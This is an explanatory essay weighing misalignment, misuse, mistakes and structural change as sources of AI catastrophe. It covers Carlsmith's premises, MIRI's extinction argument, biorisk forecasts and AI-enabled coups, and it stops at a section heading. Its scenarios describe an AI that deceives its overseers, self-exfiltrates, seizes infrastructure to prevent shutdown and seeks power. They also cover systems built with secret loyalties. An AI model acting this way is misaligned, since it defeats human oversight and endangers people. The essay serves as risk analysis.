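# Which sources of AI risk are most likely to cause a catastrophe, and how severe each would be

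## What is being compared and how a source's share of the risk is counted

Artificial intelligence (AI) may contribute to disasters on the scale of a major war or pandemic, and researchers, AI companies and governments disagree about the most likely source. The four main candidates are usually called misalignment, misuse, mistakes and structural risk. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals nobody intended it to have. Misuse means that a person uses AI to do harm on purpose. Mistakes are cases where an AI system gets something important wrong. Structural risk is the risk that competition and social change bring about a disaster that no single actor controls.

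Some of the disagreement over how to rank the sources is about AI itself, such as how hard it is to make a system's goals match its developers' intentions. Some of it comes from how people count the risk. Two people can agree on every event that might happen and still rank the sources differently, because they use different thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe, expect different safeguards, or divide responsibility differently when a disaster has several causes.

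### The four sources

Analysts at first sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added a third category, structure, meaning the way a technology changes the incentives of everyone around it. A later Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), in effect splits accidents in two, according to whether the AI system knows that it is causing harm its developer did not intend.

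Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Suppose a company lets an AI system run its computer security and most of its research. The system deliberately gives its overseers false reassurances and copies itself to machines outside the company. It also takes control of power and communications networks so that nobody can switch it off, and millions of people die in the breakdown that follows.

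Misuse means that a person or group deliberately uses AI to cause harm or to seize power illegitimately. For example, a small group might use an AI model to design a contagious pathogen, then make and release it.

An AI system makes a mistake when it causes harm nobody intended, without pursuing a goal of its own against its operators' wishes. Shah and colleagues describe an AI agent that runs a power grid and causes a power cut by overloading a transmission line it does not know needs maintenance. A power cut that spread across a continent in midwinter and lasted for weeks could kill enough people to be a catastrophe.

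Structural risk is the risk of harm from competition, incentives or the combined effect of many actors' choices, with no single system or person at fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use nuclear deterrence as an example. Deterrence depends on each state's confidence that it could strike back after a first attack. If AI made it much easier to find submarines and missiles, states would lose that confidence, and even a state with purely defensive aims would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. Any resulting war need not involve an autonomous weapon, a malfunction or a malicious user.

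The four categories overlap. Shah and colleagues call their areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", giving the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They also use "knowing" very broadly. If training has left a model convinced that its developer is wrong and that some harmful action is good, they count the harm as misalignment, where another author might call it a mistake. Structural risk also overlaps with the other categories, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that reserving the term for cases where structural causes are especially important leaves its limits vague.

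Negligence is harder still to place because it falls between accident and misuse. In the forum discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant reads the post as saying that much of the existential risk, perhaps most, comes from events that nobody intends but that somebody negligently allows. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, adds in the same discussion that the labels differ in what they imply about blame. He notes that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing, while "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

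### Catastrophe, probability and loss

A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of a million deaths or more, though published studies use different thresholds. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed 50 million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would very probably recover from it. A permanent AI-run dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe even if few people died when it began. A source that produces many recoverable disasters can therefore rank high for catastrophic risk but low for existential risk.

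Estimates also come in two forms. An absolute probability is the chance that a source causes a catastrophe within some period. A conditional share is the chance that the source was responsible, given that a catastrophe has happened:

share of source *s* = P(*s* causes a catastrophe) ÷ P(a catastrophe happens)

Suppose one forecaster, Anna, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 2% and attributes three quarters of that risk to misalignment, while another, Ben, puts the chance at 20% and attributes two fifths of it to misalignment. The chance of a misalignment catastrophe is then 1.5% for Anna and 8% for Ben. Only Anna regards misalignment as the dominant source, but Ben thinks a misalignment catastrophe is more than five times as likely as she does. A source's share can also rise while its probability stays the same. If better safeguards halved the risk from misuse, for example,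 misalignment would make up more of the remaining risk.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 from "unaligned AI" and about 1 in 6 from any cause. Unaligned AI therefore makes up roughly 60% of the total, if one ignores overlap between the causes. This is its share of the risk from all causes, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and not misalignment's share of the risk from AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord as saying that he concentrates on an AI system seizing control because he finds it the most plausible route, and that experts disagree about whether the greatest threat is this, a slow slide into an AI-controlled future, or deliberate misuse. The post describes it as unclear whether the 1 in 10 includes the slow slide and the misuse.

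The safeguards a forecaster assumes can change how the sources compare as well as the overall level of risk. Ord's estimates allow for the serious effort he expects humanity to make, and he writes that they would have been substantially higher had he assumed business as usual. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe over five years, both under business as usual and with pragmatic mitigations. Their definition of catastrophe also includes financial losses above $100 billion, and their risk categories overlap. Under business as usual, the panel's average was 21% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. With mitigations, the averages fell to 12% and 7%, so competitive dynamics went from about four fifths as likely as weapons and cyberattacks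 to cause a catastrophe to less than three fifths as likely.

Probability alone still leaves out size. The standard way to combine the two is expected harm:

expected harm from source *s* = Σ P(*s* causes outcome *o*) × loss(*o*)

The sum runs over every outcome *o* that the source might cause. In an invented example, mistakes have a 5% chance of killing a million people, and misalignment has a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion. The expected deaths are 50,000 from mistakes and 8 million from misalignment. Misalignment is fifty times less likely to cause a disaster but accounts for 160 times the expected deaths. The calculation is simpler for someone who cares only about existential catastrophe. *A critique of The Precipice* points out that all such outcomes have a similar downside, so the ratio of two risks is roughly the ratio of their probabilities.

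### Immediate causes and necessary causes

The formula contains the phrase "*s* causes outcome *o*", but most disasters have more than one cause, so a source's share of the risk depends heavily on how causes are counted. In an invented example, there are 100 possible AI catastrophes, all equally likely and equally bad. The immediate cause is a misaligned AI system in 40 of them, misuse in 30, structural change alone in 20, and a mistake in 10. Developers are also racing one another to build more capable systems, which leads some to skip tests and release models early. Without the race, 30 of the 40 misalignment catastrophes and 15 of the 30 misuse catastrophes would not happen.

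Misalignment ranks first, with 40 catastrophes, if we count only immediate causes. If we count every necessary cause, meaning every factor without which the catastrophe would not have occurred, structure ranks first with 65, made up of its own 20 and the 45 that needed the race. Misalignment still has 40, misuse 30 and mistakes 10. The shares add up to 145 because 45 catastrophes are counted twice.

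Epidemiologists have long explained that the shares of a risk attributed to different causes can correctly add up to more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, illustrate this with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who both smoke and drink, there are 12 cases per 100,000 person-years. If the same people drank but did not smoke, there would be 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75%. If they smoked but did not drink, there would be 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The shares add up to 142% because some of the cancers needed both causes and are counted under each. Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum of such shares has no upper limit.

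Even specialists are tempted to make the shares of different causes add up to about 100%. *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* (Krieger, 2017) compares two versions of a famous table. In 1981 Richard Doll and Richard Peto published best estimates of the proportion of US cancer deaths due to tobacco, diet, alcohol and other factors. The estimates added up to 97%, although both men knew that causes interact. Peto's 1985 version had nearly the same entries but added a line giving the total as "200 or more".

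Counting by immediate cause has the advantage that each disaster goes into exactly one category, so the shares add up to 100%. But the immediate cause may simply be whatever acted last. Rothman and Greenland give the example of a light switch, which people think of as the cause of the light because the wiring and the bulb were already in place. Zwetsloot and Dafoe make the same complaint about AI, citing the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The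 crash is an accident by immediate cause, but counting necessary causes would also attribute it to competition.

Counting necessary causes is a problem when a cause is defined so vaguely that it is necessary for everything. Rothman and Greenland note that if "environment" means all that is not genetic, then 100% of every disease is environmental. "Structure" can be defined just as broadly, since every AI catastrophe requires that somebody had a reason to build the AI. The 65 in the example is meaningful only because it is measured against a specific alternative, a world without a race between developers. A forecaster can also make the opposite error and leave out a cause because it is present in every case and so explains no differences between them. If all the scenarios being compared contain a race, the forecaster will notice what varies, such as the system's goals or the attacker's skill,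 and may omit the race.

A source's share of the risk also depends on how delays are counted. Epidemiologists usually treat a factor as a cause of a death if the death would have come later without it. If the race had never begun, some of the 45 catastrophes might still have happened, but ten years later. Whether that delay counts as prevention depends on what people would do with the ten years.

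### Why a ranking of risks is not a ranking of priorities

A funder or a government mostly wants to know how many catastrophes the next unit of money or effort would prevent. This is a third way of counting, and it needs information that the other two don't contain. The last column below shows how many catastrophes one further unit of effort would prevent if it were spent entirely on one source.

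| Source (all figures invented) | Immediate cause | Necessary cause | Prevented by the next unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| Misuse | 30 | 30 | 4 |
| Structural | 20 | 65 | 1 |
| Mistakes | 10 | 10 | 3 |

Misuse now comes first and mistakes second, although mistakes are the smallest source under the other two counts. Structure comes last because, in this example, races between companies and states are very hard to stop. Different invented numbers would give a different order.

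Ord proposes that the world spend on each risk in proportion to its contribution to the total risk, provided that all the risks are equally tractable (equally easy to reduce with a given effort) or that nobody knows which are more tractable. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that this condition often fails. It argues that scientists understand biological risk fairly well and that most of the remaining obstacles are engineering and regulation, while nobody has a precise account of how unaligned AI would cause a disaster. The paper takes this as a reason to expect less from each unit of effort on AI, but offers that as a judgment, without measurements.

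Tractability also depends on who is doing the work. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind describe structural risks as "a much bigger category" but leave them out of their plan, because such risks often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to create. A legislature could accept the same description of the risks and start with the structural ones. Expert surveys do not settle which risks are most tractable either. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their panel how tractable each risk was, and they say their prioritisation is based on perceived danger.

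Work on one source of risk can also change the size of another. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want can do it for people who want to cause harm. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. Where the side effect occurs, the calculation should include it. If a unit of effort prevents two misalignment catastrophes but causes one misuse catastrophe, it prevents one catastrophe on net.

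It can be a mistake to rank the sources once and then work down the list. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, shows that this procedure can fail to achieve the greatest reduction in risk when the benefits of different activities are uncertain and correlated. Overlapping causes create a similar problem even without the uncertainty. Suppose a government works down the necessary-cause column and begins by ending the race, which prevents 45 catastrophes. Misalignment is next with 40, but 30 of those also needed the race, so eliminating misalignment would prevent only 10 more. Eliminating misuse, one place further down, would prevent 15.

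## The case that misaligned AI is the largest source

People who rank misalignment first usually start from the idea that a misaligned AI system more capable than its operators would be an adversary, adapting to whatever people did to stop it. After something went wrong, it could notice that they were investigating, hide the evidence and change its plans, whereas an overloaded power line that blacks out a region stays where it is while engineers look for it.

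Many such systems could also fail at the same time. A company can run thousands of copies of one trained model, and every copy will share any fault in the model's goals. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who set out the case in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, expects systems from rival developers to fail together as well, because if nobody has worked out how to make very capable systems safe, every developer's system will be unsafe.

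Supporters of this view also doubt that people could recover from an AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human values gain lasting control over the world. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, wrote in 2023 that the world is reasonably robust against extinction but not against takeover, and that with takeover there is "no outer feedback loop keeping things on the rails". Survivors of a war or a plague can rebuild and pass new laws, but people living after a takeover might have no power to fix what went wrong, even if they understood it. Christiano was replying to Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, who was more sceptical than Christiano of existential risks that do not involve a takeover and thought it would take active effort to derail the world.

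A terrorist group or a would-be dictator also hides, plans and adapts, so the argument gives a stronger reason to rank misalignment above mistakes and gradual social change than above misuse. Ranking misalignment above misuse also requires believing that the AI systems would be far more capable or far more numerous than the people who want a catastrophe.

### How much of the risk supporters attribute to it

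Christiano estimated a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI. AI takeover made up 22 points of that, the largest share but slightly less than half. Another 9 points came from most people dying for other reasons, such as more destructive wars, and 15 from failures such as a permanent dystopia. He asked readers to treat these numbers as having half a significant figure. Ngo's rougher figures gave takeover 24 points out of 31, or about three quarters, and he left a third of his probability for outcomes that fit none of his categories.

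In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI at 1 in 10, three times his estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. He starts from roughly even odds that AI systems able to outperform humans at almost every task will arrive this century, so the 1 in 10 implies about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if they do. The two estimates don't compare misalignment with AI misuse, because the pandemic figure includes pandemics engineered without AI and leaves out other kinds of misuse, such as using AI to seize a country.

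Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a higher probability over a much shorter period. In the comments on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), he put the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years at "like 35%". He also called takeover the main reason he expects massive human fatalities in the next decade, although how many people a takeover would kill is disputed.

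All these estimates come from people who chose to work on the problem. Another commenter on the survey pointed out that someone who thinks advanced AI is far away has little reason to become an AI safety leader. Even people who worry about AI agree little about how dangerous it is. Scott Alexander's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed estimates of the danger from 2%, for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, to above 90%, for Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

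### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report helps to locate the disagreement because it gives each premise its own probability. He is concerned with AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over it. In the table below, each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

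| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| Developers have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
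| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Many people would now raise Carlsmith's 65% forecast for technological feasibility. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI will be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. That threshold differs from Carlsmith's, but someone who expects it to be met so soon would put feasibility close to 100%, which raises his final estimate to about 8%.

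The premise about incentives depends on planning being useful. A system that can run a long project alone is worth more than one that needs constant instruction, though narrower tools might do most of the valuable work. Carlsmith thinks it is highly plausible, but not guaranteed, that planning and an understanding of the wider situation give a competitive advantage, and he says it would be very reassuring if they did not.

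Carlsmith's central technical judgment is the 40% he gives to safe systems being much harder to build than systems that only appear safe. If they are, a developer in a hurry ends up with one that only appears safe. His worry rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that money, computing power and freedom from being switched off help with almost any goal, so a system whose goals are slightly wrong may still have reason to seek them. A later section covers the evidence on how hard alignment has been so far.

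The next two premises are about what happens outside the laboratory. The 65% allows for the possibility that developers will keep unsafe systems away from situations in which they would seek power. If the systems do cause great damage, people will try to correct the problem, and Carlsmith thinks they are more likely to succeed than fail. The last premise leaves a 5% chance that the world turns out well even if humans lose power.

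Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in a note of May 2022. He had always treated his numbers as rough, and gave a range from 0.1% to 40%.

### Whether other AI systems would keep a misaligned one in check

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Carlsmith worked, asked several people to review the report. One reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), thought Carlsmith had greatly underestimated society's ability to correct the problem. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he argued that competition already keeps in check powerful agents whose goals differ from everyone else's, such as Amazon and China. A misaligned AI system would likewise appear among many other advanced AI systems, and people could tell some of them to fight it. People could also cut off its computing power, if necessary by intercepting chip shipments or firing missiles at data centers.

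Aschenbrenner concluded that doom would require one of two special conditions. Either one system improves so fast that it leaves every rival behind, which he called "foom", or many systems deceive people in correlated ways for years while people give them more and more control. He found the second somewhat implausible because the systems would have to seem harmless throughout testing and then through years of use, including in the armed forces of opposing countries.

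Carlsmith replies in the same document that neither condition is necessary. No single human has taken over the world, and human institutions compete with one another all the time, but chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them. He imagines a world run by AI systems that each try to maximize clicks on a different website. These systems might hold one another in check indefinitely while humans lost the ability to compete with any of them.

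He also doubts that the proposed remedies would work. An unsafe system told to fight another unsafe system still has goals of its own, and its operators would be tempted to give it more resources to help it win. Controlling chips helps less than it seems to, because running a system takes far less computing power than training it. He expects plenty of deception but no grand conspiracy. A system might copy itself onto the internet and quietly make money there, and this might become one of the many problems the world lives with. Some systems might not need to deceive anyone, because they would be so profitable that people would use them despite knowing the danger.

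Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith still disagree about how long people could stay competitive without safe AI of their own. Aschenbrenner thinks narrow AI tools, control of hardware and existing armies would be enough. Carlsmith calls such advantages a temporary fix, if they work at all, because the misaligned systems keep improving. But his reply depends on the premise about alignment. If developers learn to build safe systems that are about as capable as unsafe ones, the safe systems can do the checking Aschenbrenner describes, and the chimpanzee comparison no longer applies.

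### Whether multiplying the premises understates the risk

Other critics thought Carlsmith's number was far too low. Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, pointed out that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and saw nothing to justify that much confidence. He suspected what some writers call the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster who divides a claim into many steps is often reluctant to put any step near 100%, so the product is small even when the claim is well supported, as when six steps at 80% each give 26%.

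Forecasters may also struggle to assume, when judging each premise, that all the earlier ones are true. At the fifth premise, they have to assume that safe systems have proved much harder to build than unsafe ones, and that unsafe ones have already done a trillion dollars of damage. A forecaster who is still picturing today's world may give the premise too low a probability. The conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

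Carlsmith accepted that these are real dangers. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, and said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all six original premises. But he thought that not dividing the claim up also has drawbacks, because it can hide how many separate things must be true. A forecaster in the same discussion noted that good forecasters often divide claims up this way, since people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

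Small biases in Carlsmith's six figures can change their product a lot. If each figure were ten percentage points higher, capped at 100%, the product would be about 13%, compared with 1.6% if each were ten points lower.

### The argument for near-certain extinction

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, would put several of these steps close to 100%. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that building a superintelligence with anything like current methods would almost certainly cause human extinction. They use "superintelligence" to mean an AI system better than humans at essentially every mental task.

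Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behavior scores well. They don't write its goals into it, and nobody can read the goals off the numbers afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the goals that emerge to match the training only loosely, much as evolution favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food and yet produced people who enjoy sweeteners with no calories. They argue that a superintelligence with equally unexpected goals would have uses for the matter and energy that people need to live, and a reason to stop people from building a rival. They add that developers could not fix the problem by trial and error, because the first serious failure of a system that can kill everyone would leave nobody to try again.

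The book's claim is conditional and has no date, so someone who expects superintelligence to take more than ten years can accept it and still give a low estimate of the risk in that period. The claim leads directly to the demand in *The Problem*, an essay from the same institute, that governments halt development.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gives a less pessimistic account in *Success without dignity*. He divides the task into aligning the first roughly human-level systems and then, with those available, stopping misaligned systems and keeping AI aligned as it surpasses human level. Once aligned human-level systems exist, he expects the world to change so much that almost any outcome is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that methods that work on weaker systems need not work on the first one strong enough to take over. Much therefore depends on whether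 lessons from systems that cannot take over also apply to systems that can. Carlsmith also counts help from early, less dangerous AI among the main ways things could go well. Karnofsky is still worried, though, and Alexander's 2023 list has him at 50% on a somewhat related question.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is much further from the book's view. He puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, and the chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at perhaps 8%, so misalignment is only about a quarter of the AI risk he estimates. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* disputes his reasoning but welcomes his admission that even a risk of about one in fifty is insane to accept. He and the book therefore agree that the world should do much more about misalignment, although they disagree about whether it is the largest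 source of AI risk.

### What would have to go right

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, sets out how humanity could survive, whereas Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for humanity to lose control. The paper begins with two claims, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. It then describes four main ways one of these claims could be false. The paper counts extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destroying humanity, and it considers a period of a few thousand years.

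Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, but Cappelen and colleagues point to the steady gains developers have made by using more computing power, and to the talent and money now going into the field. They add that superintelligence may not be necessary, since millions of human-level systems could be dangerous enough if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons.

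Humanity might ban the research, but each developer has a reason to continue because it keeps most of the reward while everyone shares the risk. A frightening accident could bring governments together, but the more likely accidents may be too small to persuade anyone. Carlsmith had a similar doubt about Aschenbrenner's suggestion that a scary failure would lead to a moratorium. There may be only a narrow range of ability in which a system can frighten every government and still fail to take over.

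Even a powerful system that is indifferent to humanity, with no reason to destroy it, would need energy and materials that people also need, and it might resist people's attempts to control it. The company that built it would also not stop there, according to the paper, because the company would have no use for a system that ignored people and would go back to work on one it could exploit.

Lastly, people might reliably detect and disable any system that aimed to destroy them. Cappelen and colleagues object that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and that small risks accumulate over time. For example, a hypothetical 0.1% chance of destruction each year comes to about 63% over a thousand years. They treat Aschenbrenner's hope that rival misaligned systems will keep one another in check as an extreme version of this detect-and-disable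 scenario, and doubt that the balance would last long enough.

The paper treats the four stories as layers of protection. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the risk is the product of their chances of failing, each estimated assuming the earlier layers have failed. The table shows the chance of success that five imaginary forecasters in the paper give each layer.

| Forecaster | Scientific barrier | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Risk of destruction |
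|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

A forecaster who gives all four layers the same chance of succeeding must put that chance at about 68% to bring the risk down to 1%. That estimate is harder to defend than it sounds, because the layers can fail for the same reasons. For example, if alignment fails because AI systems have come into conflict with people, those systems will also be harder to oversee.

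This method shares a weakness with Carlsmith's. Dividing the route to disaster into more steps tends to lower the estimate, and adding layers of protection has the same effect here. Four layers, each with a 50% chance of failing, would leave a risk of 6.25%, while eight would leave 0.4%. A sceptic can also question the time frame, because the same invented risk of 0.1% a year adds up to less than 10% over one century. Cappelen and colleagues say that their challenges apply to shorter periods too, but the argument about accumulating risk is much weaker over those periods.

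The product also does not measure misalignment alone. A scientific barrier or a ban would prevent an AI takeover and also keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Alignment might not stop terrorists from using AI, since an aligned system might still follow the instructions of someone who wants to cause harm.

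## The case that deliberate misuse is the largest source

People who worry most about misuse make two arguments, and someone can accept either without the other. The first is that if AI lets millions of ordinary people cause mass death, just one who wants to could cause a catastrophe. The second is that presidents, generals and heads of AI companies could use AI to take power and keep it.

### When many people could cause mass death

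In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one by luck. A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Nobody knew in advance that making a bomb would be so difficult, and Bostrom asks what would have happened if any science student could have built one from common materials.

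Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

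A weapon can be dangerous in this way because it is very easy to make or because one use does enormous damage. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one crude nuclear bomb. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions with one release, he expects civilization would probably fall within a few years. He notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

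A short formula gives the chance of at least one attack in a year. Suppose *N* people are able to carry out an attack, and each independently has a yearly chance *p* of doing so. Each person refrains with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and

P(at least one attack) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The table gives the result for some invented values.

| People able to attack | *p* = 1 in 100 million | *p* = 1 in 10 million | *p* = 1 in 1 million |
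|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 9.5% | 63% | more than 99.9% |

In the middle column, the yearly risk rises from one in 10,000 to almost two in three, even though nobody has become more malicious. While the risk is small, it is close to *N* × *p*, so an estimate of *p* that is off by a factor of 100 puts the risk off by roughly the same factor. That estimate also has to cover every step from forming the intention to succeeding on a large scale. People also don't act independently. Bostrom expects that a first attack would give other people the idea.

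Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a reason to expect *p* to rise with *N*. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argues that ability and motive rarely go together at present. Somebody who could release a plague probably has years of training, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose. There are exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, the biodefense researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo. But none of the attackers Amodei discusses used a contagious agent, which he thinks was beyond their abilities. If AI could guide an unskilled person through the same work, more people would be able to attack and a larger share of them would want to, which corresponds to moving both down and to the right in the table.

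### Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

Researchers have quantified this argument mainly for biology. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They also asked how that chance would change if large language models (the systems behind AI chatbots) reached certain abilities. The table gives the median expert's answers.

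| Scenario | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards include company measures against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and a law requiring suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By the experts' estimates, these safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the increase from 0.3% to 1.25%. The generalist forecasters gave similar estimates of the effect of AI's abilities. Over a decade, a constant yearly risk of 0.3% would add up to about 3%, and one of 1.5% to about 14%.

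Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, reports in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers would put the risk closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%. But forecasters may have been imagining a system that would also be a great help in a laboratory, and a model can answer written questions well without helping a novice much in practice. A later section covers measurements of how much models help novices in practice.

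These figures also don't directly measure the chance of a misuse catastrophe. Their threshold is 100,000 deaths, a tenth of a million, and people could cause an epidemic by accident.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, addresses the question more directly because it models deliberate attacks by lone individuals. The author supposes that AI enables another 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to synthesize a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the extra deaths by the extra probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, which is enough for a catastrophe. The author calls the model simple, and it relies on past cases and expert judgment because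 no such attack has happened.

### When a few people could seize power

A lone attacker can kill without anyone's cooperation, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, that even dictators rely on other people to stay in power. A dictator needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders. If a president tells the army to close the legislature, officers can refuse, officials can delay and somebody can warn the press. A plotter therefore has to win over many people in advance, any of whom might give the plan away.

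AI systems that could do this work would remove the need to persuade anyone. Davidson and colleagues concentrate on systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offense. They describe three ways in which such systems would make a coup easier:

- A leader could make an institution's AI workforce loyal to him personally. If AI systems replaced most of an army's soldiers and answered to one commander, few people would be left to refuse his orders.
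- Somebody could build a secret loyalty into AI systems during development. A ministry or an army might then install systems that serve a person outside it.
- A few people in an AI company or a government could keep the most capable systems to themselves, and gain power with them before anyone else had anything comparable.

Davidson and colleagues think that heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to plot a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy. In an interview, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson discusses military coups, private groups that build their own AI-controlled forces, and elected leaders who use AI to dismantle checks and balances. An elected leader could do this gradually, with no single step that looks like a coup.

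Better alignment could make coups and other kinds of misuse easier. Developers could train systems to refuse illegal orders, which would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers provide today. But the people who control the training could also remove the refusal, so Davidson and colleagues propose checks on them. AI projects would audit their systems for secret loyalties and share the most capable ones with several parties, and governments would buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

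A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* thinks a human coup attempt would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems to seize power. The plotter would have to trust the systems to carry out the coup, and could not easily use people to control them. If the systems then kept the power for themselves, misalignment would be the immediate cause of the catastrophe, but it would not have happened without the misuse.

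### How Amodei weighs misuse against misaligned AI

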